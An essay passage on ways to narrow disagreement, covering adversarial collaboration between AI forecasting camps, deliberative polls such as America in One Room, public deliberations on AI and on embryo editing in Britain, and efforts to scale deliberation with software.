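Adversarial collaboration has done somewhat better in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had tried it. About 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify. Those scientists could often run an experiment together, which isn't possible for predictions about the year 2100.

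### Opponents who write together

A less formal collaboration produced more agreement because it focused on the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a joint essay, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

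Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement. All the authors think that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control nuclear weapons or other critical systems, and that independent auditors should test advanced models. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, and agree that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous. They still disagree about whether AI that automates AI research would quickly become superhuman or be slowed by the need for real-world feedback.

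A legislator can act on several of these proposals without first deciding which camp is right. But opponents can also agree on something false. The essay predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own. Less than a year after it was published, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the forecast already looks wrong, at least for mathematics. This weakens the policy proposals less, since they were chosen because they seemed sensible however fast AI develops.

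### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. It begins like an ordinary poll, with a questionnaire for a random sample. The organisers then send participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with opposing views check the briefing for balance before it is sent.

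Participants usually meet for a long weekend. They discuss the proposals in small groups, whose moderators must not reveal their own opinions. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants fill in the first questionnaire again, in private. A control group answers the questionnaire both times without taking part.

The main difference from a citizens' jury or a citizens' assembly is that participants don't have to reach a joint verdict. In a citizens' jury, up to about two dozen people try to agree on recommendations. A citizens' assembly does the same with a larger group over several weekends.

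The best-known example is "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports how opinion changed on 47 proposals, 26 of which had sharply divided the parties. On 20 of those 26, the parties ended up significantly closer together, or on the same side, compared with the control group. The table gives average support for four of the 26 before and after the weekend, on a scale from 0 to 10.

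| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

The gap between the parties often shrank without both sides moving towards the centre. On refugees, Democrats moved further from the centre, and Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats' position. On the savings bond, both parties moved against the proposal, Democrats more so. The Green New Deal is one of the few cases where the gap didn't shrink.

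People also came to dislike the other party less. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while ratings in the control group hardly changed. Participants with the most extreme opinions warmed the most, though they started from the lowest ratings, so they had the most room to rise.

Discussion may explain why these results differ from those of Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, in which participants read a balanced account alone and became more divided. When organisers of deliberative polls have tested the briefing without the discussion, it has changed opinions little or not at all. Fishkin and colleagues think that discussion works because people try harder to be accurate when they have to give reasons. Participants in Bolsen and Druckman's study did the same when they expected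 to justify their opinions. Many partisans had also never seriously considered the other side's arguments. The Dallas briefing also removed the usual party cues by not naming the candidate or party behind each proposal.

People willing to spend a weekend on politics may be unusually open to persuasion, and a control group that only fills in questionnaires can't fully rule this out. The changes of opinion also faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the 26 proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. Ten months later, the participants had moved most of the way back on this score, and the difference from the control group had more or less disappeared. But the participants remained more engaged with politics, and the weekend affected how they voted more than a year later.

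### Deliberation about AI

Organisers have used these methods to discuss AI, mostly how people should use it. In early 2024, Belgium held a citizens' panel in which 60 randomly selected residents drew up advice on AI over several weekends. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* put the contents of a Colorado law to 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups for both. The law covers software that helps make decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare.

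A month later the same lab asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants became more open to these uses if the agent had to protect privacy or ask for approval before it finalised anything. In an earlier experiment with a control group, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues similarly found that people who learned about concrete uses of AI in official decisions became more supportive of it, according to *Science and Technology*, a publications page of Stanford's CDDRL.

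The results don't show that fear of extinction would also shrink, because people learn very little about superintelligence from finding out how an agent books a delivery. They also don't show whether deliberation would narrow the partisan gap over extinction. A good test would be to give Republicans and Democrats a briefing that both Yudkowsky and Pinker had checked, and ask them about the risk before, after and a year later.

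### Embryos, patients and Parliament

Britain has more experience of organised discussion about genetics. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a few genes of their own, and faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child inherits a tiny amount of DNA from a third person, and a daughter can pass it on. Newspapers called these children "three-parent babies".

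The debate took about four years. In 2011 the fertility regulator asked a panel of scientists to review the technique's safety, and in 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published an ethical review. The regulator then consulted the public through workshops, a representative survey, open meetings and an online questionnaire. It reported broad support in 2013, although the people who chose to fill in the questionnaire were more hostile than those in the survey. The Church of England wanted more research before any change in the law, and Catholic bishops objected to the destruction of embryos.

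In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the technique by 382 votes to 128. The parties let their members vote as they liked, so voters received no clear party cue. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. The long consultation may have helped keep the issue from becoming partisan, but so may the technique's narrow purpose of preventing disease rather than enhancing people.

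The tools used to edit embryos could one day serve both to prevent disease and to enhance people. From 13 to 16 September 2022, a citizens' jury met near Cambridge to discuss whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government should consider allowing embryo editing for serious genetic conditions, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023). The 21 jurors all had personal experience of genetic disease. Before they met, the organisers set out the main objections in *UK Citizens Jury to bring a patient voice to decisions*. Some people believe that embryos are not ours to manipulate, some fear that society would become less accepting of disability, and others expect that only the rich would benefit.

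The jury voted to ask the government to consider changing the law. Reid-Kelly writes in *Should we allow genome editing of human embryos?* that the jury's 15 recommendations centred on transparency, inclusivity and equal access to treatment. Equal access addresses the worry about the rich and is close to what Bostrom and Ord suggest for enhancement.

The verdict is weaker evidence of support than it may sound. Someone who opposes nearly all embryo editing could still answer yes to a question about "any circumstances", and agreeing to "consider" something is not a commitment to do it. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) also stresses that the jurors were not a random sample. Their views are no less valuable for that, since they know what these diseases are like, but nobody can infer from them what the British public would decide.

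### Letters, debates and social media

Open letters are good at showing that respected people hold a view. The one-sentence 2023 statement on AI risk made it much harder to claim that only cranks worry about extinction. But a letter has no room for conditions or replies, and someone who puts the risk at 1 percent can sign the same sentence as someone who puts it at 50 percent.

Competitive debates let people reply. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun argued against it. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and that share fell by a few percentage points afterwards. Opinion moved the other way after Soares's talk at Harvard, so the direction may depend mostly on who is speaking. Under the Munk Debate's rules, the side that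 gained votes won, which rewards debaters for persuading the audience and not for admitting a good point. Pinker gave much the same reason for refusing to debate Alexander.

Social media lacks most of what makes a deliberative poll work. Users choose whom to follow, so they mostly hear arguments for what they already think. They also post in front of their own side, which gives them a reason to agree with it. Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization" predicts that people in these conditions will become more extreme. But Fishkin and colleagues didn't compare their weekend in Dallas with a weekend online, so the evidence for this contrast is indirect.

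Ordinary public discussion is still useful to people who want to understand a dispute. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes an algorithm that mapped the arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. As in the adversarial collaboration, the two sides disagreed mostly about causes and predictions, and much less about morality. A patient listener can therefore learn where experts differ without eight weeks of meetings, though the experts themselves may not learn anything.

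### Who writes the briefing and who pays

The organisers of a deliberation have a lot of influence over it because they define the problem and choose which policies to discuss, two of the four triggers that divided state legislators. The embryo jury's handbook, *UK citizens’ jury on genome editing* (Costa, Patch and colleagues, 2022), was written by staff at the body that commissioned the jury and the charity that ran it, though an oversight group approved the text. A suspicious reader might also notice that "America in One Room" moved participants left on four of its five topics.

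It moved them to the right on the fifth, the economy, which is some evidence that the briefing wasn't biased. More than 90 percent of participants also strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them, but people don't always notice what a briefing leaves out. Letting each side write its own case would be a stronger safeguard. Organisers could also have different teams write two briefings and give each to a randomly chosen half of the sample. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the choice of author would matter much less.

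Sponsors may want legitimacy more than advice. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the forum on AI agents, and Meta had earlier worked with the Stanford lab on a deliberation about chatbots, described in *Navigating the Future of AI*. Outside organisations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the forum's briefing. But the forum was about how companies should build and deploy agents, and a company can accept any answer to that more easily than being told to stop. Critics could ask the companies to publish all the results and say in advance which decisions the results might change. If a company later drops a profitable feature because participants objected, the charge of seeking legitimacy will look much weaker.

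Funders with a stake in a question don't always get the answer that suits them, though. Open Philanthropy funds work on AI risk, yet in the collaboration it paid for, well-informed sceptics still put the danger at about 1 in 800.

### Beyond a few hundred people

The philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why people who took no part in a deliberation should accept its results. She points out that if the participants changed their minds, many people outside the deliberation will now disagree with them. One answer is that the results are advice about what the public would think in good conditions. That advice is useful to a government, but it doesn't make the millions of people who took no part any less angry with each other.

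Another approach is to include far more people. In 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy in 104 online groups. Software moderated the discussions, limiting each turn to 45 seconds, prompting quiet members to speak and intervening when someone was rude. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that opinion changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals. Most Republicans came to support serious action to cut greenhouse gases, and Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power stations.

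Software can also search participants' own suggestions for points of agreement. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tested a process that uses "bridging-based ranking", which favours statements that appeal to groups who usually disagree. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 95 percent of one and 35 percent of the other like one proposal, while 60 percent of each like a second. The first proposal is more popular overall, at 65 percent compared with 60 percent, but a bridging system would rank the second higher. GPT-4 then turned the points of agreement into draft policies, which experts and the public revised. This saves a lot of work, but when the question is about AI, it also means that an AI company's product helps write the answer.

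Briefing people within an ordinary survey is cheaper still. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) tells respondents about existing problems with AI, such as biased or mistaken decisions, as part of its questionnaire. A University of Maryland survey summarised by CISSM found that 83 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats would ban deepfakes from political advertisements. Surveys like this can reveal existing agreement, but respondents don't meet anyone from the other party, so there is little reason to expect them to like each other more.

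Even automated groups would have to be very numerous to affect a whole country. A million Americans would fill 100,000 groups of ten and still be fewer than one adult in 250. Timing would also matter, because opinions drift back within months. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a national "Deliberation Day", on which citizens would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election, so that they would still remember the other side's arguments when they voted.
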